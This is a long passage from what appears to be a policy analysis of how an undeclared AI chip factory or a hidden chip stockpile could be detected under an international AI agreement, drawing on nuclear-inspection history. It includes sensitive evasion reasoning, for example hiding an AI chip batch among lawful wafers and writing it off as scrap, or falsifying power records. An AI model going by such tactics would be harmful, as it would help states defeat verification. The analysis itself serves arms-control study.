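Parshall also calculates how many random inspections it would take to find at least one hidden group of chips. If an evader has spread 131 groups over 235,000 possible sites, inspectors who want a 95 percent chance of finding one within two years need about

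3 × 235,000 ÷ 131 ≈ 5,400 visits,

or 2,700 a year. American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. Random visits work here because the evader has 131 secrets to keep. With one fab among 401 similar plants, inspectors would have to visit 381 of them for the same chance of success. That is still a manageable number, but images or power data could cut it to about 21 if they were as good as the invented test, with a 90 percent chance of success.

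The main obstacle to using these results to find a secret fab is that they depend on trustworthy meter readings. Parshall assumes that investigators have such readings, and leaves aside sites that generate their own power. Both assumptions are reasonable when a government is looking for a private company that breaks its rules. But a government that built a secret fab would probably also control the utility, and could falsify the records or give the fab its own power station. Foreign inspectors would then need their own meters on the grid, which the agreement would have to allow. Without them, outsiders could still look for the substation, power lines and power station in satellite images.

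## Would purchases, insiders and spies give away a secret chip factory?

Satellite images and power records could lead analysts to a suspicious building, but would seldom show whether it was a secret fab or a lawful one. At the nuclear sites, evidence from purchases or from people inside usually showed what a building was for. A fab has different suppliers and a much larger staff than a nuclear site, so purchases and insiders would not reveal its purpose in quite the same way.

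### What the suppliers know

Purchases exposed nuclear programmes because few lawful buyers wanted the goods. Chip tools are ordinary industrial products, and China spent a record $49.5 billion on them in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. An investigator would therefore learn very little from an order for etching machines.

Some products are more revealing, because advanced fabs depend on them and hardly anyone makes them. The best example is the EUV machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print a chip's finest patterns. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. The most advanced weigh 180 tons, and a machine costs about $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China. Smuggling such a machine would be much harder than hiding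 centrifuge parts in a few shipping containers, as the Khan network did.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Two or three companies dominate the supply, according to notes on the draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It. A state with a secret processor fab would have to buy this memory or make it secretly too. The notes therefore suggest monitoring memory plants, processor fabs, packaging and assembly, as well as EUV machines.

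Baker proposed in 2023 that inspectors monitor the sales of fab suppliers, looking for purchases that nobody has declared. For large machines the check is simple:

missing machines = delivered − found at declared fabs − proven scrapped.

Suppose a supplier has delivered 200 machines to a country. Inspectors count 193 at declared fabs, and the owners can prove that they scrapped four, so three are missing. Inspectors wouldn't know where those three are, but they would know the serial numbers and the last owners, and could start asking questions.

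The check is weaker for materials that a fab uses up, such as the light-sensitive coating on the wafers. Suppose a country has 50 full-size fabs, and inspectors can match the coating they buy to the wafers they produce within 2 percent. The uncertainty is then

50 × 0.02 = 1 full-size fab.

A secret fab could run entirely on what the lawful ones appeared to waste.

Suppliers also service their machines after selling them, so an ASML engineer who maintains a machine knows where it is and whether it is running. But owners can avoid these visits. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese fabs already use outside engineers and unofficial parts to keep older ASML machines running. Reuters found older ASML lithography equipment for sale at Chinese auctions as recently as October 2025, and its sources said that intermediary companies sometimes hide the real buyer. Customs records and banks' reports of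 unusual payments could help to trace such deals. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest both methods for AI hardware in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, but they warn that shell companies and local manufacture would defeat them.

Inspectors would also need the supplier's government to cooperate, and governments already disagree about ASML. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop the company selling its machines to Chinese customers or servicing the ones they already have. That could cost ASML as much as $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026 (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). A servicing ban might slow Chinese chipmaking, but it would also end the visits from which inspectors could learn where the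 machines are.

### How far China can do without foreign machines

Foreign suppliers' records can't reveal machines that a country makes itself. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reported in July 2026, citing a source, that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun mass-producing lithography machines. The machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength than EUV, and a layer of water that sharpens the pattern. The company reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML supplies about 130 comparable machines a year.

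DUV machines can print finer patterns than they were designed for by exposing the same layer several times. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips this way on ASML machines. In May 2026 Huawei promised "a big leap ahead" in chipmaking. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) notes that if Huawei can mass-produce 1.4-nanometre chips, it will overturn the industry's view that mass-producing chips at 5 nanometres or below requires EUV. Most of today's AI chips come from 5-nanometre processes, so a secret fab might not need an EUV machine.

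Five machines a year sounds negligible, but a small secret fab would need very few. ASML's best DUV machine can expose 330 wafers an hour, or

330 × 24 × 30 ≈ 238,000 exposures a month.

Suppose each wafer needs 100 exposures, which is only a guess. A full-size fab processing 25,000 wafers a month would then need

25,000 × 100 ÷ 238,000 ≈ 11 machines.

A fab with a fiftieth of that capacity, which could still supply one large training run, would use about a fifth of one machine's time. Machines stop for repairs, and the Chinese design is much less capable. The Financial Times compared an earlier version to an ASML model from 2008. Even so, one or two machines might be enough.

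Analysts at JP Morgan Chase said that making a handful of these machines was very different from making tools reliable enough for mass production. That difference is less reassuring for inspectors than for ASML's shareholders, because a government making chips in secret could accept slow output and many spoiled wafers. Poor alignment would be a more serious problem, since each repeated exposure has to line up with the last.

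China is further from replacing EUV machines. Reuters revealed in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made any working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source with a claimed 90 percent of its parts made in China. It produced 15 watts, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, so the prototype had

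15 ÷ 600 = 2.5 percent

of the power. The company promised a commercial version in three to five years. But experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade, according to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that such announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States to lift its export controls. The Shenzhen laboratory is harder to dismiss as publicity, since the Chinese government tried to keep it secret.

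Foreign suppliers are losing market share faster in other kinds of equipment. Chinese companies supplied 35 percent of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. Their share was over 40 percent for etching and for depositing thin films, but only 18 percent for lithography. Aishengna's machines still contain many critical components from Japan, so for now inspectors could monitor sales of those parts instead. An agreement could also require Chinese toolmakers to let inspectors examine their accounts, but a government hiding a fab could falsify them, just as it could falsify electricity records.

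### Who would know, and whom could they tell?

A full-size fab would employ more than 1,000 people, several times as many as South Africa's secret bomb programme and far more than the few senior officials who, by American accounts, knew about Fordow. Suppose everyone who knows that a plant is illegal has a one in 1,000 chance each year of telling an outsider, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people talks within *t* years is

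1 − 0.999ⁿᵗ.

| People who know | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 percent | 22 percent |
| 300 | 26 percent | 78 percent |
| 1,500 | 78 percent | Over 99 percent |

The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, but the table shows why the number of people who know the secret matters more than the number who work at the site. Someone who installs centrifuges in a guarded tunnel probably knows that the work is sensitive. A technician in a secret fab would do the same job as thousands of people in lawful fabs and might not know that the government had failed to declare the building, so the number who knew could be closer to 50 than to 1,500.

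The Shenzhen laboratory shows how far a government can go to keep chip work secret. Recruits from ASML received identity cards in false names and had to use those names even with former colleagues they recognised. Huawei, which helps coordinate the project, keeps its teams isolated from one another. Staff on its chip teams often sleep on site during the week, and those on sensitive tasks have limited access to their phones. The wider effort involved thousands of engineers, and despite these precautions, people who knew about it talked to Reuters. But the public did not learn of the prototype until several months after it was finished and about six years after the government initiative behind it began. Foreign intelligence services may have known earlier.

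*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes three ways of learning from staff: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The paper deals mainly with hidden data centres and forbidden AI training, but much of what it proposes would also suit fabs.

The proposed whistleblower programme is meant to work even if the state is watching employees' phones and computers. Employees would go in person to an office that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that the employer could not tell who had reported something. Inside, employees could check the employer's declarations about work they knew and point out anything false.

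Workers at a secret fab may not know that it is illegal. Inspectors could still learn about it by showing an engineer who services chip machines a list of declared fabs and asking whether he has ever worked at one that isn't on it.

The state would be denying that the secret fab existed, so it would not send the fab's staff to such interviews. Inspectors would have to rely on suppliers, builders and former colleagues. They could also look for specialists who leave declared companies and seem to disappear. Two ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. Contacts of this kind also provided the first lead at Al Kibar. European privacy laws limit how far ASML can track people after they leave.

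Money might persuade more people to talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who received $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. Baker and colleagues propose paying only for allegations that others can confirm, to discourage people from inventing them. They also suggest offering asylum. Someone who had exposed a government's secret fab would probably need that more than money.

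They say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes and interviews work, since a determined state could restrict the secret to a few loyal people and train them to lie. They also warn that AI may reduce the number of people needed for AI development. If fabs also came to need fewer engineers, there would be fewer potential informants.

### Is there anyone like the Iranian exiles?

No exile movement is known for exposing chip plants. The group that exposed Natanz wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, and revealing a secret nuclear plant helped its case. Engineers who leave the Chinese chip industry are more likely to look for another job than to campaign against the industry.

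The closest counterpart to the exiles so far is the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group in Washington. In August 2023 it warned that Huawei was building a secret network of fabs to get round American sanctions. According to Business Recorder, the association said Huawei had acquired at least two plants and was building three more. The association told Bloomberg that Huawei had hidden its role by registering them under other companies' names. Its members include ASML, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, according to Mobile World Live. Such companies hear about new fabs from customers and suppliers, but they also compete with Huawei or sell to its rivals, so outsiders would have to check the association's claims as carefully as the exiles' claims.

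The American government had acted on part of the network before the public warning, as it had at Natanz. In December 2022 it restricted sales to one of the companies, PXW, because PXW might pass equipment to a sanctioned buyer. In October 2024 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) asked for similar restrictions on other companies. They pointed out that a state-owned investor in Shenzhen controlled both PXW and the memory company SwaySure, and that former Huawei executives ran SwaySure. Journalists had also visited some of the sites.

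Some of the committee's evidence was weak, including answers on a Chinese question-and-answer website. But the case shows that a fab disguised as a private business leaves job advertisements and records of its owners and directors. A government could avoid most of these by putting the fab on a military base, although it would then have to explain why the base needed so much power and so many deliveries.

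### What rival governments could find out

Spies could recruit informants and break into officials' computers, as they apparently did at Fordow and Al Kibar. A fab would give them many more people and computers to target.

Intercepted communications might be harder to interpret for a chip factory than for a nuclear site. When North Korean nuclear officials dealt with Syria, the contact was suspicious in itself. Chip engineers talk to foreign suppliers every day, so analysts would have to find the conversations about the illegal project among a huge number of ordinary ones.

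The chance of discovering a secret fab would depend a lot on where it was. The United States and China already watch each other's chip industries closely. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips to see whether they reach China, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on this rivalry, since the United States and China would each have their own reasons to catch the other cheating.

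That reasoning doesn't apply to a country that neither regards as a serious competitor in chips. A fab there could go unnoticed for years, as Kangson did. Governments may also keep what they find to themselves, as the United States, Britain and France did for months with Fordow. If they publish an accusation, other countries may not be able to check it.

### Dust on the walls and chips in the machines

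Inspectors at Iran's Kalaye workshop could prove that Iran had lied because they found enriched uranium where Iran said there had never been any uranium. But a secret chip factory uses the same silicon, gases and metals as a lawful one, so samples wiped from its surfaces can't show whether the owner declared it. The samples might help expose a false cover story, for example if a supposed warehouse contained chipmaking chemicals, but they wouldn't distinguish a chip factory from a display factory.

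The chips would be better evidence, because a state may want to sell them or put them in products, whereas a bomb programme keeps its uranium locked away. In September 2023 Huawei and SMIC released a phone containing a 7-nanometre chip despite American export controls, according to a timeline by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Anyone who bought the phone could take the chip out and examine it.

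An agreement could make a stray chip much more incriminating. Under the system Baker describes, every advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier, and states would have to report where it was. If inspectors found a chip with no registered identifier, they would know somebody had broken the rules. According to the notes on the draft treaty, today's AI chips are easy to tell from other chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

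Like the enriched uranium on North Korea's aluminium tubes, an unregistered chip would not lead inspectors to a building. It could come from a secret fab, but also from a declared one that made more than it reported, or from a stockpile that predated the agreement. A cheating state could also copy the identifier of a lawful chip. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and manufacture, so inspectors might struggle to tell a genuine chip from a doctored one. And if the state kept all its secret chips in a secret data centre, inspectors might never obtain one.

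### Turning a tip into a finding

Baker lists three measures against undeclared fabs. Governments would use satellites and other intelligence to look for signs of construction. Inspectors would monitor suppliers' sales. If either raised suspicion about a particular site, inspectors could demand to enter it, which Baker calls a challenge inspection.

Basic nuclear safeguards give the IAEA only a weak right of entry. It rarely makes special inspections, because governments expect it to have credible evidence of a violation first. Inspectors therefore need evidence before they can enter the building where they expect to find it. An AI agreement would need to let inspectors in on much weaker evidence, because even a good satellite test might flag 20 lawful plants for every secret one.

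Once inside a suspected chip factory, inspectors would have an easier job than nuclear inspectors. If the agreement required states to declare every fab, inspectors would only have to show that an undeclared building contained one. The owner could remove wafers and files in a few hours but would struggle to remove the lithography machines. At Kalaye, by contrast, the case came to depend on microscopic particles.

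A state could instead hide illegal production inside a declared fab. To detect this, Baker suggests instruments that record how much the machines produce, searches for unlisted machines and secret rooms, and continuous checks on everything that leaves the site. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and interviews with staff. Interviews could be especially useful. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to a chip's design, because it has to pass several rounds of approval and testing. Chipmakers would probably resist close monitoring to protect their trade secrets.

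Baker tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable, partly because a cheater would have to get past several separate checks. This argument is less convincing for a small fab with domestically made machines, because foreign suppliers would have no sales to report and a challenge inspection is useful only after other evidence has identified the building. Inspectors would then depend on satellites and informants.

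Much of the evidence would also be ambiguous, and Baker and colleagues describe several possible responses. Inspectors would first ask the state for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If the answer was unconvincing, they could concentrate interviews, satellites and inspections on the suspected site, and then ask for more intrusive access. In extreme cases, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation. Governments could also impose partial penalties, so that a state could not get away with a series of small, deniable violations.

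The table compares each channel with its record at the nuclear sites. It assumes a full-size fab and an agreement that requires states to declare all their fabs.

| Channel | Compared with nuclear sites | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Similar | A fab is large and uses a lot of power, but it looks like many lawful factories |
| Purchases of EUV machines | Stronger | One company makes them, and they are too large and expensive to lose track of |
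| Purchases of other tools and materials | Weaker | Lawful fabs buy the same goods, and China makes more of them every year |
| Staff and other insiders | Stronger | Many more people work there, though few may know that the fab is illegal |
| Exile groups | Weaker | None is known to follow chip plants; trade associations may partly replace them |
| Intercepts and hacking | Similar | There are more targets but also far more innocent communication |
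| Swipe samples | Weaker | Lawful and secret fabs leave the same traces |
| Examination of the product | Stronger | Chips may circulate, and an unregistered one would prove a violation, though not where it was made |
| Inspectors | Stronger, if they have a right of entry | They can recognise a fab on sight, but need someone else to find the building |
| Disclosure by the owner | Weaker | North Korea could use its centrifuges to impress its enemies; a state would gain less by revealing an illegal fab |

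## Would a secret chip factory be found in time?

Several sources of information could eventually expose a secret fab, but for an agreement on AI to work, the fab must be found before it has supplied enough chips for a forbidden training run. The time available to find it depends on how long the fab takes to build and whether the state has to build one at all.

### What "in time" means

A nuclear plant must run for some time before it has made enough material for a bomb. Fordow and Al Kibar would each have needed about a year, so outsiders who identified either plant only when it started up would still have had some months to act.

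IAEA inspectors work to similar deadlines at declared plants. According to Baker, they visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to detect a diversion before the state finishes a weapon. Critics think these intervals are too long for modern centrifuges. They also argue that a bomb might need only an eighth to a half of the IAEA's "significant quantity". If so, a plant that makes one significant quantity a year could produce enough for a bomb in six weeks to six months.

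A fab is further from doing harm when it opens. The state still has to fit its processors with memory, install them in a data centre and train a model on them. In Parshall's example, 20,000 H100 chips take two years to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations. That is 40,000 chip-years of work, so

training time = 40,000 chip-years ÷ number of chips.

With 200,000 chips, the run would take about ten weeks, but the computers would draw about 300 megawatts and would be much harder to hide.

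Finding a secret chip factory helps far less once the state has finished training a model with the factory's chips. American aircraft could carry away Libya's most sensitive nuclear equipment, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that it may be impossible to verify that a state has deleted every copy of a trained model. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few. The safest deadline for finding the factory is therefore the day the state has enough chips to start training.

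### How long a new fab takes

The best-documented schedules come from the United States, which has subsidised many new fabs. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) describes how several of these fabs fell behind schedule.

| Fab | First planned opening or production | Revised date | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2024 | 2025 | Too few workers able to install the equipment |
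| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertainty over subsidies; later, demand for AI chips |
| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Possibly the wait for subsidies |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Weak demand |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies, according to the county |

The builders of a secret fab would not have to wait for subsidies, customers or an environmental review. But they would probably have more trouble than TSMC finding people to install the machines, since TSMC could negotiate openly with American unions to bring specialists from Taiwan.

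TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four years from the start of construction to production, and its second will take about five. Huawei began building its Guanlan plant in 2022, and in 2025 the plant was reportedly still at least a year from full operation. Four years is therefore a reasonable guess for how long a state in a hurry would need to build a fab, if it can get the machines. TSMC planned to start moving machines into its second fab in late 2026 and begin production in 2027, so installing and testing equipment would take about one of those four years.

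Each Arizona fab should eventually process about 25,000 wafers a month. A wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. If half of them work, the fab makes

25,000 × 60 × 0.5 = 750,000 chips a month.

A new fab would start far below that. Suppose it begins with 1,000 wafers a month and only a tenth of the chips work:

1,000 × 60 × 0.1 = 6,000 chips a month.

Even then it would have 20,000 chips in a little over three months. The first wafers might also need four months to pass through the fab, packaging and assembly. These starting figures are guesses, so the timeline is rough.

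| Step | Time since construction began |
|---|---|
| Machines begin to arrive | 3 years |
| The fab starts its first production wafers | 4 years |
| First finished AI chips | 4 years 4 months |
| 20,000 chips | 4 years 8 months |
| A run of 10²⁷ operations ends, using 20,000 chips | 6 years 8 months |

The fab's size and yield make little difference to the total time, because construction and installation take up most of it. A fab with a fiftieth of the capacity and the same poor yield would make 3,000 chips a month, so it would need about seven months instead of three.

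A shortage of high-bandwidth memory could also hold back a secret fab. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, expected Huawei to be able to make millions of AI chips in one year and then to run short of this memory the next.

### Starting from a lawful fab

A state that already has fabs could skip most of these steps by converting one. North Korea took only 17 to 19 months to convert an old workshop at Yongbyon into an enrichment plant. A fab that makes older kinds of chip has a cleanroom, gas and water systems, a power supply and trained staff. If the state needed a year to install better machines, and the later steps took as long as in a new fab, it would have 20,000 AI chips after about 20 months. This assumes that the state can obtain the new machines and that the old cleanroom suits them.

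A fab that already makes advanced phone chips might not need new machines. The operator could run a batch of AI processors among the lawful wafers. At a yield of 50 percent, 20,000 chips take about 670 wafers, which for a full-size fab is

670 ÷ (25,000 × 12) ≈ 0.2 percent

of a year's production. The batch would be ready in about four months, and the operator could write off the missing wafers as scrap. An audit that counted wafers to within 2 percent would not reveal it.

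### Which delays would be short enough?

The table uses rounded delays of two years for Natanz, three for Fordow (counted from late 2006) and six for Al Kibar. The margin is the time from identification to the state's 20,000th chip. A new fab reaches that point about eight months after its first wafer. A minus sign means the state gets its chips before outsiders identify the fab.

| Route to 20,000 chips | Time needed | Margin after a 2-year delay | After 3 years | After 6 years |
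|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fab, in a world that has dismantled its AI chip industry | 10 years or more | At least 8 years | At least 7 years | At least 4 years |
| New fab, with today's suppliers | 4 years 8 months | 2 years 8 months | 1 year 8 months | −1 year 4 months |
| Lawful fab for older chips, with new machines | 1 year 8 months | −4 months | −1 year 4 months | −4 years 4 months |
| Advanced lawful fab, secretly making AI chips | 4 months | −1 year 8 months | −2 years 8 months | −5 years 8 months |

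The ten years in the top row come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It suggests that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need "a decade or more" to rebuild. The draft agreement does not go that far, partly so that people can keep using existing AI models.

Governments also need time to respond. Israel bombed Al Kibar about five months after the decisive photographs arrived. Diplomacy was slower at Natanz, where about 16 months passed between the American tip to the IAEA and Iran's agreement to suspend enrichment. If outsiders identified a new fab after three years, they would have 20 months to respond, just enough for a negotiation as long as the one over Natanz.

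Discovery after six years would be too late to keep the state from getting its chips, but perhaps in time to stop the training. A training run on 20,000 chips would still have eight months to go. But a full-size fab could already have made several hundred thousand chips, and a state with enough hidden power could already have finished the run. A delay of nine to 16 years, as at Kangson, would be too long for every route except possibly the top one.

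The bottom row is too pessimistic, because inspectors would already be visiting an advanced lawful fab. For such a fab, the IAEA's inspection intervals are a better comparison than its record of finding hidden sites. Monthly visits would give inspectors three or four chances to notice the illegal batch, while a yearly visit could miss it. The instruments Baker proposes putting on the machines, and checks on everything that leaves the site, would help more than satellites.

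The margins also depend on how much computing is dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* lists proposed agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Twenty H100s, which one wafer would supply, could exceed the lowest limit in two years.

The requirement is also falling. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, four years of construction would reduce 20,000 chips to

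20,000 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 250.

Extending the fastest rate over four years would give an answer far below one chip, so it isn't reasonable to extend it that far. The draft agreement would restrict this kind of research to slow the fall. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds covert AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and has no conspicuous physical inputs apart from data centres. If the research continued, a state would do better to hide a few hundred chips at the start than to spend four years on a fab.

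### Is a secret fab too hard to build?

Scher and Thiergart think that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult". They suggest that international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, and a state would struggle to set up its own production without some of the field's few experts. They assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their feasibility ratings.

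The nuclear cases suggest that a secret chip factory would be hard to build, since Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria all needed foreign help with plants that are much easier to build than advanced fabs. But whistleblowers often spoke too late. The Iraqi engineer who explained the calutrons fled after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. South Korea had shared a defector's report on Kangson by about 2016, about 13 years after North Korea finished the building's exterior.

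Urs Tinner informed on Libya's project early enough to matter, but he worked for its supplier. Whistleblower programmes for chips might therefore work best if they focus on the engineers who sell, install and repair chipmaking machines. Even these engineers might notice nothing if a state used machines it already had in a lawful fab. Scher and Thiergart's argument that a whole supply chain is difficult to build does not cover that case.

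In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten make the stronger claim that a fab that can make frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to stay true for the next few years, but they think covert fabs will become feasible as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls.

Of their two reasons, complexity is stronger than size. Tarmiya and Kangson were large buildings in plain view, but outsiders could not tell from this what they were for. Size is also no obstacle to a state that converts a fab everybody can already see.

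Koopmanschap and Barten also predict that hidden computers will become a problem before hidden fabs do. They argue that however little computing a violation takes, the fab that makes the chips will be larger and easier to detect than the room that houses them. The nuclear record supports this. Syria hid its uranium from inspectors for far longer than it hid its reactor from intelligence services, and Iran hid its 1991 uranium imports from the IAEA for more than a decade. A stock of material or chips needs fewer workers and deliveries than a factory, so outsiders have less to notice.

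### Chips that already exist

Barnett also thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million belonged to owners in China, and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, enough for about 50 groups of 20,000.

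Smuggling shows that large numbers of chips can be diverted despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so a large part of the median estimate is inferred smuggling that nobody has caught.

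Investigators have learned much less from trade records. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At the roughly $30,000 a chip that Chinese universities and institutes were paying, the shipments would have contained about 440 chips, or one for every 1,500 in Epoch AI's median estimate. This is not a detection rate, because C4ADS examined only some of the possible routes, but it does show that investigators can prove smuggling without learning where most of the chips went.

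A state could also hide chips it bought legally. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that three Chinese firms ordered more than 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, a slower model that the American government was willing to let them buy at the time.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, imagines the United States and China delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. In their analysis of secret projects, its authors concentrate on chips that China diverts before an agreement begins. They give an 80 percent chance that a competent effort starting a year in advance could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The scenario has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s in the world at the start of 2029. On that figure China could hide

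200 million × 0.1 to 1.4 percent = 200,000 to 2.8 million

H100-equivalents, or 10 to 140 times what Parshall's two-year run requires.

In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100 chips. It would progress slowly, because everyone else has so much more computing power, and outsiders would very likely detect it. At the H100's efficiency it would draw about 750 megawatts, as much as six of TSMC's Arizona fabs. Newer chips need less power for the same work, and a state could divide them among many buildings, so detection is less certain than that comparison suggests.

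The nuclear cases give some reason to think one year is too low an estimate of the head start. North Korea was seeking enrichment equipment within a few years of the 1994 freeze, and Iran dug the tunnels at Fordow years before it installed anything there. A state that expected an agreement on AI could start hiding chips as soon as negotiations looked likely, and smugglers have already set up supply routes.

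However, "unambiguous evidence" is a high standard. American analysts suspected each of the sites at Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar before they were sure of it. If inspectors had the right to visit a building on suspicion alone, they might find some of the hidden chips long before an intelligence service could prove they were there.

A hidden stock of AI chips also loses its value, because the chips last only a few years. Those that a state hid on the day an agreement began would be wearing out by the time it could finish a new fab, so it would need a fresh supply to keep cheating. Outsiders would have more than four years to notice the state building a new fab, but they might have only a few months if it converted a lawful one.
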